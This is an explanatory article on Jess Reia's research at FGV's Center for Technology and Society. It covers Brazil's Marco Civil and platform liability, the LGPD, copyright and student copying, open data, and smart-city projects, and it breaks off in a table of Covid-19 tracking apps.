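# Jess Reia's work on digital rights, data protection and algorithmic governance at FGV Direito Rio's Center for Technology and Society

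## Who is Jess Reia, and what was the Center for Technology and Society?

Jess Reia is a scholar of communication and public policy at the University of Virginia (UVA) who studies how governments and companies collect and use data, especially in cities. From 2011 to 2019, Reia, who uses they/them pronouns, was a professor and project manager at the Center for Technology and Society (CTS-FGV). The center belongs to the Rio de Janeiro law school of Fundação Getulio Vargas (FGV), a private Brazilian foundation for teaching and research. Reia worked there on digital rights, meaning fundamental rights as they apply to digital technology: privacy, free expression, internet access and access to knowledge. Their projects ranged from textbook copying to the "smart city", a loose term for urban services that run on sensors, networks and large amounts of data.

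Reia came to the law school from other disciplines. According to the UVA School of Data Science, they hold a bachelor's degree in public policy from the University of São Paulo (USP) and a master's and doctorate in communication from the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro (UFRJ). From 2019 to 2021 they were a Mellon fellow at McGill University in Montreal, working on open data and how cities govern nightlife. They then moved to Virginia, where they co-lead the Digital Technology for Democracy Lab and hold an Andrew Carnegie Fellowship for 2025 to 2027. Their 2025 book, *Urban Music Governance*, is about buskers and the rules and data that cities apply to them.

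Reia wrote most of the CTS work with colleagues, so the findings belong to the people who signed them and are not positions of FGV. These are the main publications, including several that came out after Reia had left:

- 2013: *Mapping Digital Media: Brazil*, by Mizukami, Reia and Ferraz.
- 2014: "Napster and Beyond", Reia's own article on online music in do-it-yourself subcultures.
- 2018: "The Copy Shop and the Cloud", by Mizukami and Reia, a chapter on how Brazilian students get hold of their reading.
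- 2018: an article in French by Belli, Barros and Reia on the opening of public data in Brazil.
- 2019: *Horizonte presente*, a volume on technology and society by Reia, Francisco, Barros and Magrani.
- 2021: *Da fotocopiadora à nuvem*, on piracy and education, and *Da televisão ao YouTube*, on influencers and their audiences, both by Reia, Francisco, Castanheira and Mizukami.
- 2021: *Smart Cities no Brasil*, by Reia and Belli, and a chapter by Reia and Cruz on the same subject, which the two took up again in a 2023 article.

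The 2021 books came from CTS projects, and Reia had left the center two years earlier, so the books may well describe Brazil as it was before 2021.

### How the center works

CTS-FGV dates from 2003 and is still active. Its web page, *Center for Technology and Society*, lists its fields as internet governance, data protection, cybersecurity, platform regulation, digital infrastructure, artificial intelligence and data science. Copyright, the subject of much of Reia's work, is no longer listed.

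Projects typically start from a legal question and end with something a regulator could use. For a study of how social media companies account for their moderation, researchers mapped the transparency duties that apply in Brazil, then compared the commitments of the country's ten most downloaded social media apps with international standards. They presented preliminary results at the RightsCon conference in 2023 to get criticism before finishing the text. A separate group meets weekly to discuss data protection and AI law. Its stated aims include influencing regulators such as the ANPD, Brazil's data protection authority.

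Some of the work depends on outside institutions. The Open Society Foundations, a private grant-making network, commissioned and published the 2013 report that Reia co-wrote. The European Union's delegation to Brazil is a partner in "Media and Democracy", a project run by FGV's communication school and listed on the center's page. These ties don't make the findings wrong, but they are useful context for readers.

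Besides giving advice, the center helped a ministry write the bill that became the Marco Civil da Internet, Law 12,965 of 2014. The law sets out rights and duties for internet use in Brazil and is the legal background to nearly all of Reia's work in Rio.

### From a criminal bill to the Marco Civil

Molon (2015), the deputy who steered the bill through the lower house, describes the law's history in detail in *A legislação e a internet*. Branco, a director of the Institute for Technology and Society of Rio (ITS Rio), does the same in *Direito e Internet no Brasil*. Both supported the law, which is a reason for some caution about their praise.

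In the 2000s Brazil had no general internet statute, and judges improvised. In 2006 the model Daniella Cicarelli sued to have a video of her and her boyfriend on a Spanish beach removed from YouTube. Users kept re-uploading it, and a São Paulo court then ordered the companies that run the country's internet backbone to filter it out. The order was badly worded, and two of the five companies blocked YouTube entirely, cutting off about 5 million people, according to press reports that Molon cites. The court had to explain that it had meant only the video.

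Congress, meanwhile, was working on a criminal law, Bill 84 of 1999, championed by Senator Eduardo Azeredo. It set a penalty of up to six years in prison for spreading malicious code. Molon objects that it could have applied to an ordinary user whose hacked computer sent spam to friends. Opponents nicknamed the bill the "digital AI-5", after the 1968 decree that suspended civil liberties under the military dictatorship. They wanted Brazil's first internet law to be about rights, with punishment left for later.

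At a free software forum in Porto Alegre in 2009, activists proposed this to President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who agreed. The Ministry of Justice began drafting that year in partnership with CTS-FGV. The method was unusual. In a first online round, the ministry posted short texts on principles such as privacy, free expression and net neutrality, and anyone could comment on each paragraph. Officials compiled the replies into a draft bill, which they posted online in the first half of 2010 for comment article by article. Molon counts 2,300 contributions from the consultations in this period.

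The result went to Congress as Bill 2126 of 2011. Molon became its rapporteur in 2012, held seven hearings and seminars with 62 speakers, and posted a new version on the Chamber's consultation site, where it drew 2,215 comments and 140 proposed amendments. Congress then put off the final vote more than twenty times, mostly because of fights over net neutrality and platform liability. President Dilma Rousseff signed the law on April 23, 2014, during the NETmundial conference in São Paulo.

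Comment counts are evidence that the process was open, but weak evidence of influence. Public criticism clearly changed the text in at least one case. The first proposal would have made websites liable once someone notified them of unlawful content, much as in American copyright law. Civil society groups said this would invite private censorship, and Branco reports that the drafters then required a court order instead of a notice.

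Reia had no part in the original draft. Branco dates the start of the campaign for a civil framework to 2007, and Molon dates it to the 2009 forum. Both of the ministry's online rounds were over by the time Reia joined the center in 2011. Branco credits the ministry and a group of FGV professors who later moved to ITS Rio.

### What the law requires

Net neutrality is the rule that a connection provider must treat all data packets alike, whatever their content, origin, destination or service. Brazilian providers had been slowing down video but not email or searches, and some wanted to sell large websites a faster route to customers. Molon compares this to renting ambulance sirens to drivers who want to get through traffic. The law allows some exceptions, which a 2016 decree specifies.

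The law's privacy rules distinguish between the company that connects a user to the internet and the sites and apps the user visits. The connection company must keep a record for one year of when an IP address went on and off the network, but it may not record what the customer did in between. A site or app may log activity only on its own service. Neither may pass personal data to third parties without the user's free, informed and express consent, and people who close an account can demand that the company delete the data they supplied. The drafters had in mind the abuse by Phorm, an advertising firm already under investigation in Europe, which had teamed up with two Brazilian telephone companies to track what their customers clicked on and searched for.

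Under the original rule in Article 19, a platform owed damages for a user's post only if it disobeyed a specific court order to remove it, and the order had to identify the material clearly. Platforms could still remove whatever broke their own rules. The rule let platforms wait for a court order because a site that risks a lawsuit over every complaint will delete posts before considering whether the complaints are valid.

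This rule burdened people harmed by a post, who had to go to court. Branco, who defends the rule, concedes that judges are overloaded and that waiting for them is sometimes unjust. Article 21 therefore made an exception for nude or sexual images published without consent, for which a notice from the person shown was enough. The rule also excluded copyright, pending a reform of the copyright statute that never happened.

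### Article 19 after the Supreme Court

On June 26, 2025, the Supreme Court ruled by eight votes to three that Article 19 was partly unconstitutional. The majority held that the court-order rule was no longer adequate against online disinformation and crime, according to Chambers' *Brazilian Supreme Court modifies the Internet Civil Framework and expands platform liability*. Thirteen motions for clarification followed. The court decided them on June 17, 2026, and unanimously approved a consolidated text that applies until Congress passes a new law, Coutinho (2026) reported that day in *STF dá 60 dias para plataformas se adequarem às novas regras*.

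The wording of Article 19 has not changed, but it no longer works as a general shield. WILMap's *Supreme Court themes 533 and 987*, an entry in Stanford University's database of liability law, sets out the new regime, which depends on the kind of content:

| Content | When the platform is liable |
|---|---|
| Most unlawful posts, and accounts that someone reports as fake | When it fails to act on a notice, unless a diligent review left reasonable doubt about illegality |
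| Offenses against honor, such as defamation | When it disobeys a court order |
| Private email, private messages and closed video meetings | When it disobeys a court order |
| Unlawful paid ads, boosted posts and artificially spread material | Even without a notice; the court presumes fault, and the platform can rebut this by proving prompt and diligent action |
| Mass circulation of listed grave content, such as terrorism or child sexual abuse material | When there is a systemic failure; one isolated post is not enough |

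Platforms must also run complaint channels, publish annual transparency reports and keep a legal representative in Brazil. The new rules apply from August 5, 2025. The court allowed 60 days from June 18, 2026, ending in mid-August, for the duties concerning grave content.

The justices discussed detailed requirements for a valid notice and deadlines for removal but adopted neither, according to the law firm Trench Rossi Watanabe's *Brazilian Supreme Court refines its decision on application providers’ liability* (2026). The same analysis advises platforms to keep records of their moderation, especially when they decide to leave a post up after a notice. This revives the old worry about private censorship, because keeping a disputed post now requires careful review and documentation, while deleting it takes little effort. In *Intermediary Liability in Brazil*, written for the Electronic Frontier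 Foundation, an American digital rights group, Alimonti (2026) warns of such incentives to remove protected speech. The reasonable-doubt exception should soften the effect, though how much will depend on how generously judges read it.

The government has also added its own rules. Presidência da República's *Decreto nº 12.975, de 20 de maio de 2026* (2026) rewrites parts of the 2016 decree to cover the duties of connection providers and platforms, and a companion decree covers the same field. Both took effect without a decision by Congress, according to Correio do Povo's *Sem decisão pelo Congresso, decretos que elevam responsabilidades de big techs*. In July, an organization called ABLE asked a court to suspend them. According to Machado da Costa's *Governo regulou big techs no escuro, diz ação* (2026), ABLE argues that the government issued them without an impact assessment and that they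 could favor large platforms and drive out small ones.

The ANPD has nevertheless begun enforcement, opening a channel on October 5, 2026 for complaints about platforms that break the decrees. Macia (2026), in *ANPD abre canal para denúncias contra redes sociais por descumprimento de decretos*, explains that the agency will mostly review the complaints together to find patterns that justify an investigation, and will not reply to complainants.

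The Supreme Court declared its June decision on platform liability final. According to Mann (2026), in *Brazil Supreme Court Sets Dec 16 Tech Case*, the court will nevertheless hear four appeals on the subject on December 16, 2026, with Google and Facebook among the appellants. As of early December, the June decision is in force.

### The general data protection law

The Marco Civil protects personal data only on the internet, but a street camera or a transit card can reveal just as much about someone. In August 2018, Brazil adopted a law that covers personal data of every kind, the Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados (LGPD), Law 13,709. It applies to both companies and public bodies. Anyone who handles personal data needs a legal basis, such as consent. They must have a specific and legitimate purpose that the person knows about, and may use no more data than that purpose requires. They must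 also keep the data accurate and secure, be open about how they use it, avoid discriminatory uses, and be able to prove compliance. The law entered into force in September 2020, and its penalties became applicable in August 2021. Penalties include warnings, orders to delete data, and, for companies, fines of up to 2 percent of Brazilian revenue, capped at 50 million reais per violation. Reia left CTS-FGV in 2019, so Brazil had no general data protection law in force at any point during their time at the center.

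## What did Reia find about copyright, access to knowledge and open data?

### Who owned the media, and who was online

In 2010 the Open Society Foundations began a study of how digital technology was changing the news, which eventually covered 60 countries. Every national team worked from the same set of questions. For Brazil, Mizukami, Reia and Varon (2013), in *Mapping Digital Media*, drew on official statistics, audience ratings and interviews. (Varon appears as Ferraz in some bibliographies.)

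They described a market that a few owners had dominated for decades. Television reached 98.3 percent of households in 2011, and four commercial groups, Globo, SBT, Record and Bandeirantes, ran the main channels. The authors blamed politicians who used broadcasting licenses as political currency, and weak limits on owning several kinds of media at once. Reform would have to pass a Congress in which many members owned broadcasters, directly or indirectly. The switch to digital television had brought no new companies into free-to-air broadcasting.

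The internet partly offset the influence of the traditional media groups. During the mass protests of June 2013, independent groups such as Mídia NINJA streamed live from smartphones while traditional outlets lagged behind. But the traditional groups also owned some of the most visited websites, and much of the news on social media came from them.

In 2012, 40 percent of Brazilian households had internet access, but the share was only 10 percent in rural areas and 7 percent among households living on less than one minimum wage a month. Poorer people often relied on "LAN houses", shops that rent out connected computers. The authors' figures for mobile internet conflict. They put mobile broadband at 52.5 percent of active SIM cards in their summary, but at 52.5 million cards, or about 20 percent, in a table. The lower figure is probably right, since the telecommunications regulator counted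 51.5 million data plans in January 2013.

Mizukami and colleagues report that Globo had successfully pressed for copyright to be kept out of the liability rules in the Marco Civil, which was still a bill at the time. Disputes over copying therefore remained under the older copyright statute, which mattered a great deal to students.

### How students get their reading

Mizukami and Reia studied the effects of that statute in "The Copy Shop and the Cloud", their 2018 chapter in the book *Shadow Libraries*. They interviewed about twenty publishers, librarians, officials and others in the field. They also surveyed 2,340 undergraduates in medicine, communication and law in Rio de Janeiro between November 2014 and April 2015, and held a focus group for each discipline.

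From 1973, anyone in Brazil could copy a whole book once for personal, non-profit use. Universities came to depend on this. Professors left a folder of readings at the campus copy shop, and students copied what they needed. In 1998 Congress replaced the rule with Law 9,610, which allows only a single copy of a "small excerpt", made by the user for private use and with no intent to profit. The publishers' reprographic rights association, ABDR, had won the change late in the legislative process by citing an alleged 1 billion copies of entire books a year.

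ABDR at first sold licenses that let copy shops reproduce up to 10 percent of a work for 100 reais a month plus 10 reais per thousand copies. About 2,000 institutions had signed by 2004, when ABDR stopped issuing licenses and turned to enforcement. Between late 2004 and October 2005 it filed 20 lawsuits and started 150 police raids on copy shops and universities in São Paulo. Police seized professors' folders at the University of São Paulo, FGV and elsewhere. FGV employed both Mizukami and Reia when they did this research, so their employer had a stake in the dispute.

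The raids partly backfired. USP, FGV and the Pontifical Catholic University of São Paulo adopted their own rules letting students copy chapters, articles and whole books that had been out of print for at least ten years. The head of one university press told the authors that the press had quit ABDR after someone at a meeting said professors should be handcuffed.

ABDR had more success online. In 2009 a campus copy shop at USP raised its price by half, to 0.15 reais a page, and a literature student named Thiago Cândido began collecting links to scanned texts on a blog, *Livros de Humanas*. It had 2,496 books and articles when it went offline. ABDR sued and won at trial and on appeal, and no student library of that size replaced it. ABDR also sued Passei Direto, a site where students share notes, over two books. The court awarded 600,000 reais, and the parties later settled.

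The survey shows how students in each field got their reading. The authors treat these percentages as a rough impression:

| Source | Medicine | Communication | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photocopies | 38% | 44% | 17% |
| New books | 24% | 19% | 46% |
| Downloads | 24% | 29% | 25% |
| Used books | 4% | 5% | 7% |
| Other | 10% | 3% | 4% |

Law students buy more books because legislation keeps changing and they want a library for their later practice. Few students in any of the three fields knew the rules, and 68 percent could not say how much of a book the law lets them copy. The results apply only to Rio, and the authors expect more copying outside the large cities, where bookshops and libraries are worse.

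Publishers say that copying is destroying their market. ABDR's lawyer, Dalton Morato, pointed out that sales of university books fell from 30.6 million copies in 1995 to 16.9 million in 2004, although enrollment was growing and workers' average income had risen. Many of the new students went to private colleges and worked all day to pay their tuition, and ABDR feared that they would copy everything.

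Mizukami and Reia answer that this is too simple, because price drives much of the copying and students who copy also buy books. They cite a consumer institute's estimate that the books for a first semester of medicine at USP cost about $3,405 in 2012, almost six times the average monthly income of a worker in São Paulo. In their own survey, 38 percent of students said that without copying they could buy at most 40 percent of their materials. They conclude that publishers never had a serious chance of winning this market back at current prices.

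But the same survey partly supports the publishers. A quarter of the students said they could buy nearly everything, and 62 percent could buy more than 40 percent of it, so copying probably does replace some sales. ABDR's figures don't show how many sales were lost. Photocopying was already routine in the early 1980s, so it doesn't easily explain a collapse after 1995.

Mizukami and Reia would let a fair licensing system coexist with broader exceptions to copyright. They also argue that the state should use its power as a funder to support open models. CAPES, a federal education agency, runs a portal that gave universities access to 37,818 journals in 2015. Its journal budget grew from $21 million in 2004 to $99 million in 2014. The portal helps researchers and graduate students, but the undergraduates in the survey seldom needed journal articles. Public money also pays for much of what university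 presses publish, yet many of those books are not free to read.

Mizukami and Reia also co-wrote a 2021 Portuguese-language book on the subject, *Da fotocopiadora à nuvem* ("From the photocopier to the cloud").

### Why copyright reform stalled

An attempt to loosen the 1998 law began well before the survey. In a short commentary, *Reformando a lei de direitos autorais*, Reia and Mizukami (2015) explain why it had not succeeded. They clearly favored the reform, and Reia took part in the policy process, so this is an account by participants.

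The Ministry of Culture, then under the musician Gilberto Gil, set up a forum for artists, researchers, companies and civil society groups that ran from 2007 to 2009. The government then posted a draft bill online for comment article by article, as it did with the Marco Civil. Comments opened on June 14, 2010, and the government extended the original 45-day deadline to August 31. The site received 7,863 contributions. Global Voices' *Brazil* (2010) reported just over 1,200 on July 30, so most seem to have arrived after the original deadline.

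The draft and the debate around it included several new exceptions to copyright:

- People could copy a whole work once for personal, noncommercial use if they had acquired it legitimately.
- A general clause covered education, research and creative reuse, provided that the use did not interfere with normal sales or unjustifiably harm authors.
- Libraries and museums could copy works to preserve them, according to Colombo (2010), in *Brazil's Discussion on Copyright Law Reform*.
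- Users could bypass digital locks under certain conditions, according to Creative Commons, an organization that promotes open licenses.

The draft also required copy shops to obtain authorization and pay royalties, at least half of which would go to authors. Hardly anyone liked this requirement. One publishers' association doubted that anybody could collect the money, and another called the chapter redundant because the 1998 law already allowed licensing. Free culture advocates feared that the royalty system would override the new exceptions. Colombo wanted the government to listen more to artists and keep the debate from becoming ideological.

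A clause in the first article saying that copyright should operate in harmony with competition and consumer law also drew a hostile reaction. Reia and Mizukami thought the clause was obvious, and they attribute the reaction to how lawyers learn copyright. Brazilian law schools rarely teach it as a separate course, and lawyers for rights holders often write the textbooks.

Politics did the most damage to the copyright reform. Dilma Rousseff, who became president in 2011, appointed a culture minister, Ana de Hollanda, who was close to the recording industry and to ECAD, the central office that collects music royalties. De Hollanda removed the open licenses from the ministry's website and replaced Marcos Souza, the official in charge of the reform. Marta Suplicy took over in 2012 and revived the bill, but the government never published the version that went to the president's office. It then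 gave priority to the Marco Civil, and the 2014 election delayed the bill further. The only part that passed was Law 12,853 of 2013, which put the collective management of music royalties back under state supervision.

Reia and Mizukami were hopeful in early 2015 because Juca Ferreira, who had led the ministry during the 2010 consultation, had just returned as minister. But they warned that new exceptions might have little effect in practice, because platforms such as YouTube already used software to detect and block copyrighted material, and Universal Music could delete files from SoundCloud directly. A student or teacher with a legal right to use a work would still have to get past these systems.

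Rousseff's impeachment in 2016 interrupted the reform, and the next government dismissed Souza again. A new consultation followed in 2019, but the copyright secretariat published neither the contributions nor a detailed analysis of them, so Lana, Houang and Becari (2023) obtained the contributions through freedom of information requests for *Reforma da lei de direitos autorais*. They found that the contributions covered new topics as well as the familiar conflicts between interest groups. The general reform never passed, and the "small excerpt" rule remains.

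### Open data and the people in it

The access-to-information law, Law 12,527 of 2011, made those requests possible. It lets citizens request information from every level of government, and Mizukami and colleagues welcomed it in 2013 as filling a long-standing gap. With open data, public bodies publish their data without waiting for a request, in a form that others can reuse. The OECD's *Open Government Data in Brazil* therefore looks at whether data are available and accessible, and whether the government helps people reuse them.

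Belli, Barros and Reia discussed the rules and governance of this process in a 2018 article for the *Revue française d'administration publique*. Barros had already worked on a related problem with a colleague from CTS-FGV and two researchers from Brazil's web standards community. *Os degraus da implementação efetiva no Brasil* (Burle, Venturini and colleagues, 2015) examines how local regulations under the access law affect open-data portals. Local rules matter because a federal right to information is of little use if the city or state that holds the data has no working way to provide it.

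The federal government adopted an open-data policy in 2016, but Possamai and Souza (2020), in *Transparência e Dados Abertos Governamentais*, describe a gray area of restrictions on access. Privacy is part of the difficulty. Governments now collect far more data, much of it about identifiable people. Langenegger (2023), in *Publication and sharing of data by public authorities*, a doctoral thesis at USP, treats this as a conflict between the public's right to see what the state holds and each person's right to privacy and data protection. Publishing a file can help citizens check on an agency but also expose the people listed in it.

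Since the LGPD took effect, officials have had to weigh it against the access law. Some legal scholars worry that agencies will use data protection as an excuse for secrecy, and want officials to read the two laws together and balance the interests case by case. The Ministry of Labor has started withholding RAIS, a historically open employment database, on the grounds of trade secrecy rather than privacy. It did not first assess what harm disclosure would cause.

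In their studies of media and copyright, Reia and their co-authors called for a more active state, with stronger checks on media ownership, public supervision of royalty collection, and public funding that favors open access. But their history of the copyright bill shows the risk of relying on the state, because a change of minister was enough to stop years of work.

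## What did the smart-city project study and find?

From 2017 to 2019, Reia and Luca Belli, a colleague at CTS-FGV, ran a project called "Discrimination and Data Control in Brazilian Smart Cities". Reia's work on copyright and open data dealt mostly with federal policy, but this project studied the technology companies and consultancies that began in the 2010s to offer Brazilian cities help with writing their own rules on local matters. The Open Society Foundations, which had commissioned the 2013 media report, funded the project.

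Reia and Belli's open-access book *Smart Cities no Brasil* (2021) contains the main results. Only the first three of its five chapters come directly from the project. The chapter on video surveillance is a translated report from a separate study by the Igarapé Institute, a Brazilian think tank, and the one on Covid-19 apps covers events after the project closed. In *Cidades inteligentes no Brasil* (2023), Reia and Cruz returned to the fieldwork and also analyzed technology master plans, in which cities set out their digital projects.

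### How the project chose its cities

Reia and Luã Cruz did the main fieldwork between March 2018 and June 2019. They interviewed researchers, officials and company representatives, filed freedom of information requests, analyzed laws and policies, and attended trade fairs. Their case studies were São Paulo, Curitiba and Rio de Janeiro, the top three in the 2017 Connected Smart Cities ranking. The company Urban Systems produces this ranking, and the organizers of one of the fairs present it there every year.

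Rio fell from third in the ranking in 2017 to fourteenth in 2019. Cities seldom change that much in two years, so the ranking is probably not a stable measure of how they work. It was still a reasonable way to find places where the industry was active, and many of the big fairs took place in the same cities.

The selection method was poorly suited to finding typical cities. All three are in the wealthy South and Southeast, where illiteracy was about 3.5 percent, compared with 13.9 percent in the Northeast. Reia and Cruz acknowledge in their 2021 chapter that the three cities do not represent Brazil, which has 5,570 municipalities.

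### What counts as a smart city

IBM registered "smarter cities" as a trademark in 2011. City governments, academics and activists later took up similar language without agreeing on what it meant. Reia and Cruz therefore treat the smart city as a "technopolitical agenda", a continuing process in which people and organizations reshape a city through technology and politics. This leads them to ask who proposes a system, who benefits from it and which rules its backers want to change.

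The approach suits a study of influence, but it sets few limits on what counts as part of the smart-city agenda, which can include free Wi-Fi, rental scooters, police cameras and a bill on public contracts. Yasodara Cordova, who wrote the chapter on metadata in Reia and Belli's book, takes nearly the opposite view. She wants regulators to adopt a clear definition, because otherwise officials can't set targets and residents can't check whether a project has met them. Auditors face a similar problem, since they can't add up a city's spending on a category without limits.

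The United Nations took up the smart-city label in 2016. Habitat III, a UN conference on housing and cities, met in Quito from October 17 to 20, according to ALAI's *As Agendas da Habitat III* (2016), a magazine issue about the event. Governments there adopted the New Urban Agenda, a set of guidelines for the next two decades of urban development. In item 66 they committed to "adopting a smart-city approach" that would use digital technology, clean energy and new forms of transport. Sur's *Nueva agenda urbana y smart city*, a commentary on the conference, describes the attention to technology as clearly new compared with the earlier meetings in Vancouver and Istanbul.

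In a chapter of the 2019 volume *Horizonte presente*, Reia criticized the clause. As Reia and Cruz summarize the argument, governments had adopted a vague concept that mainly reflects corporate interests, without enough thought about data protection, discrimination or accountability. The conference's preparatory paper on smart cities partly supports this argument, since it presents smart cities as a viable option for the future but never mentions privacy or data protection.

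The evidence of corporate influence is weaker. Reia and Cruz cite Balbim, who reported that 37 of the 141 exhibitors in Quito were international companies and banks. Balbim also found the words "information", "communication" and "technology" 41 times in the final text, and "right" only 23 times, but word counts can't show who put the words there. The document was also the first of its kind to include the right to the city, the claim that all residents should share in a city's benefits and decisions.

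### The trade fairs

Reia and Cruz visited the Smart City Expo in Curitiba in 2018 and 2019. They also attended two São Paulo fairs in 2018, Smart City Business America and Connected Smart Cities. Sponsors and partners included Microsoft, Cisco, Huawei, the energy company Engie, state-owned companies and government bodies.

A ticket to the talks in Curitiba cost about R$1,200, more than the 2019 monthly minimum wage of R$998. The exhibition hall was free, so anyone could look at the products, but only ticket holders could hear the discussions. Prices at Connected Smart Cities were similar. Smart City Business America was even less accessible and also charged for its exhibition.

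Men made up at least 70 percent of the speakers in Curitiba and 74 percent at Connected Smart Cities. The authors based these figures on the event programs and warn that gender identity makes such counts difficult. On the board and technical committee of the institute behind Smart City Business America, 28 of the 31 members were men. The authors also observed that few Black, Indigenous or LGBTQIA+ people took part in the discussions, but they give no figures.

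The Curitiba event also had a VIP room where mayors and companies could talk in private, and the researchers could not get in. Henrique Frota of Instituto Pólis, an organization that campaigns for the right to the city, told them that these events are sales fairs and that civil society groups are never included. He also said that Pólis had too much other work, so exclusion isn't the only reason such groups stay away. Connected Smart Cities was somewhat more open and accepted proposals from outside researchers.

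High prices and sales pitches are normal at trade fairs, but these fairs matter because mayors attend in their official role, collect prizes for their cities and meet suppliers. At the 2015 Smart City Business America, mayors and companies signed a joint commitment to strengthen public-private partnerships and presented it to the UN's agency for cities. Reia and Cruz argue that the fairs create demand as well as display products. This is plausible, but they don't trace any particular purchase to a meeting at a fair, and the closed rooms would make that very hard.

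### Lobbying and the case for partnerships

In November 2016, members of Congress formed a caucus for "smart and human cities", which had 257 members. It wanted tax exemptions and looser rules for public-private partnerships (PPPs), which are long-term contracts under which a company finances or runs a public service. Law 11,079 of 2004 regulates PPPs. In 2018, a federal industrial development agency published a list of the legal obstacles that companies and politicians complained about, starting with the rules on public purchasing.

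Caucuses like this one get no public money, and their only privilege in the lower house is the right to request meeting rooms. Companies and interest groups sometimes pay for their work, and because Brazil did not regulate lobbying, they could do so with little scrutiny. In this case they don't seem to have gained much. The caucus expired in January 2019, and the four bills it supported were still pending when Reia and Cruz wrote their 2021 chapter.

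There is a serious case for PPPs all the same. The chapter sets out the version by Victor Antunes, a private consultant:

- **Finance:** Most municipalities collect too little tax to pay for large projects and depend on federal money.
- **Integration:** A city that buys from many companies may end up with systems that can't work together, and a single supplier avoids this.
- **Speed:** Companies move faster than public offices, and they have a reason to hurry if the city pays only once the service is complete.

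Frota called the government's emphasis on PPPs disastrous. He argued that because a company needs a return, the financial design also determines whom a project serves and how it fits into the city. Reia and Cruz add that companies often approach mayors directly, without public debate. Residents may then get equipment that soon becomes obsolete, that nobody maintains, or that was never a priority for them.

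These risks are real, but recognizing them doesn't solve the funding problem. According to the research, President Jair Bolsonaro abolished the Ministry of Cities on his first day in office in 2019, which left small towns with less federal support and more reason to look for private partners. The integration argument is easier to answer, because open technical standards also let equipment from different companies work together, without tying the city to one supplier. As for speed, the best-documented PPP project in this research made no progress for years.

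### Juazeiro do Norte and Campinas

That project was in Juazeiro do Norte, a municipality in the northeastern state of Ceará and the first in Brazil to pass a smart-city law. It began when SPin, a São Paulo consultancy also active at the fairs, offered to carry out feasibility studies and design a public-private partnership. The city authorized it to do so.

The company that won the PPP contract, not the city, would have to reimburse SPin R$1.2 million for the studies, provided that the city used them and went through with the tender. SPin could recover its costs only if the city chose a PPP, so it had a strong reason to recommend one. The winning company would presumably have tried to earn the money back through the contract.

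In June 2018 the city council passed the resulting master plan as Complementary Law 117. Its priorities include transport, street lighting and sanitation, and it provides for public Wi-Fi, advisory councils and development funds. Article 28 envisages a control center to improve services such as public security. Article 29 lists ways to fund the projects, including data mining, advertising and user fees.

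According to Reia and Cruz, the city held no public consultation, and the plan never mentions privacy or data protection. This omission is serious because the plan treats data as a source of income. A public Wi-Fi network, for example, can record which devices connect, where and when. The Marco Civil's consent rule still applied to the sale of such data, but the plan gave officials no guidance on how to comply.

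Almost five years later, Juazeiro had not carried out the measures. Explanations included obstacles at the state audit court, the pandemic and a change of local government. People from every sector had told the researchers that new governments tend to drop their predecessors' programs, and Juazeiro fits that pattern. By 2023, neither the harms that Reia and Cruz feared nor the promised improvements had happened.

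In Campinas, in the state of São Paulo, the city government instead led the work on a strategic plan for 2019 to 2029 and opened it to comments by email for almost two months in early 2019. According to Reia and Cruz's 2021 chapter, the plan includes measures on data protection, privacy and cybersecurity. It also favors open-source software built on internationally accepted standards.

The authors suggest that broad participation can change how a city handles data. They may well be right, but two plans are too few to show it. Campinas consulted the public and also kept a private company from leading the process, so either choice could explain the difference. The timing could also explain it. Brazil adopted the LGPD, its national data protection law, in August 2018, two months after Juazeiro passed its law and about six months before Campinas opened its consultation. Officials in Campinas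 therefore had the LGPD to follow, although it was not yet in force.

The date doesn't fully excuse Juazeiro, because the Marco Civil had been in force since 2014 and Brazil had been debating a general data law for years. A better test would be to compare the Campinas text before and after the consultation, to see whether the privacy measures came from the public or were there from the start.

A city with a careful plan may not be careful in practice. Campinas was among the first Brazilian cities to use Huawei's facial and license-plate recognition, according to the chapter on video surveillance in Reia and Belli's book.

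### Salvador, Vitória and São Paulo

SPin's representatives said publicly that they hoped to produce similar plans elsewhere, and named Salvador as a likely place. Salvador, the capital of Bahia, held a tender in 2019 and paid the winner, Consórcio Salvador Smart City, R$4.5 million to write its plan. The city launched the plan in May 2022 but had not made it public by the time Reia and Cruz submitted their article. Vitória, the capital of Espírito Santo, held no tender and hired the institute behind the Smart City Business America fair.

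SPin, the Salvador consortium and the institute have business partners in common. Reia and Cruz describe this as orchestrated action by private agents who profit from guiding cities on issues such as public security and transport. The shared partners are good evidence that the market is small and closely connected, but orchestration is a stronger claim, and the Salvador consortium won its contract through a competitive process. Reia and Cruz also take part in digital rights advocacy, as they disclose in the article, and their language is sometimes closer to advocacy than to neutral assessment.

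Reia and Cruz's favorable example is WiFi Livre SP, São Paulo's free public Wi-Fi program. City officials designed its 2019 policy with the consumer rights institute Idec, local law firms and other groups. The network has more than 600 access points, many of them in low-income areas, and Reia and Cruz say it respects the Marco Civil and the LGPD. Much of this account comes from an interview with someone who worked at the city's technology department, so an outside check would be useful.

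The rental companies Grow and Lime put electric scooters on the streets of Rio and São Paulo, and within a month several city departments were dealing with accidents and complaints. The cities then wrote rules, and the companies left most of Brazil. Reia and Cruz see this as the usual sequence, in which a city first allows or buys a technology, then faces conflicts over it, and only later regulates it.

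### Searching for Curitiba's projects

In a chapter of Reia and Belli's book, Cordova tests whether an ordinary resident could follow a smart-city program. Curitiba suited the test because it had twice been a finalist in the World Smart City Awards and promoted a local innovation scheme called Vale do Pinhão.

In January 2019 Cordova searched the city's transparency and open-data portals for the term "smart city" and for typical equipment, and found nothing. She explains that the city records such purchases, if it makes them, in general packages that combine software, hardware and services, so nobody can work out what a project cost or whether it achieved anything. The city offered five mobile apps, but in her view they were ordinary digital services and did not let people interact with lighting, water or transport.

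The purchases may well appear under other names, so an empty search does not prove that the records are missing. Cordova's point is largely that this naming problem makes records hard to find. She proposes metadata, or standard labels that describe each record. If every city tagged its cameras by purpose and location, residents could find them in the purchasing records and check whether they were really at those locations. She offers the 2020 sanitation law as a model because it requires open data about water and sewage services.

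Cordova builds her proposal on three levels of standards from the British Standards Institute. Strategic standards help a government set priorities and evaluate results, process standards cover buying and managing projects, and technical standards cover the equipment. She argues that cities need to settle these matters at the planning stage, because transparency is hard to add to a system already running.

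### Covid-19 apps

The pandemic gave governments a reason to adopt tracking tools quickly. In the last chapter of Reia and Belli's book, André Ramiro and Mariana Canto examine four of them, which they chose for their popularity, press coverage and available documents:

| Tool | Main use | What happened to the data, according to its operators |
|---|---|---|
| Dycovid (Pernambuco) | Warned users who had been near an infected person | Stayed on the user's phone |
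| Monitora Covid-19 (Bahia) | Let users report symptoms and receive medical follow-up | Went to a cloud service and the public health system |
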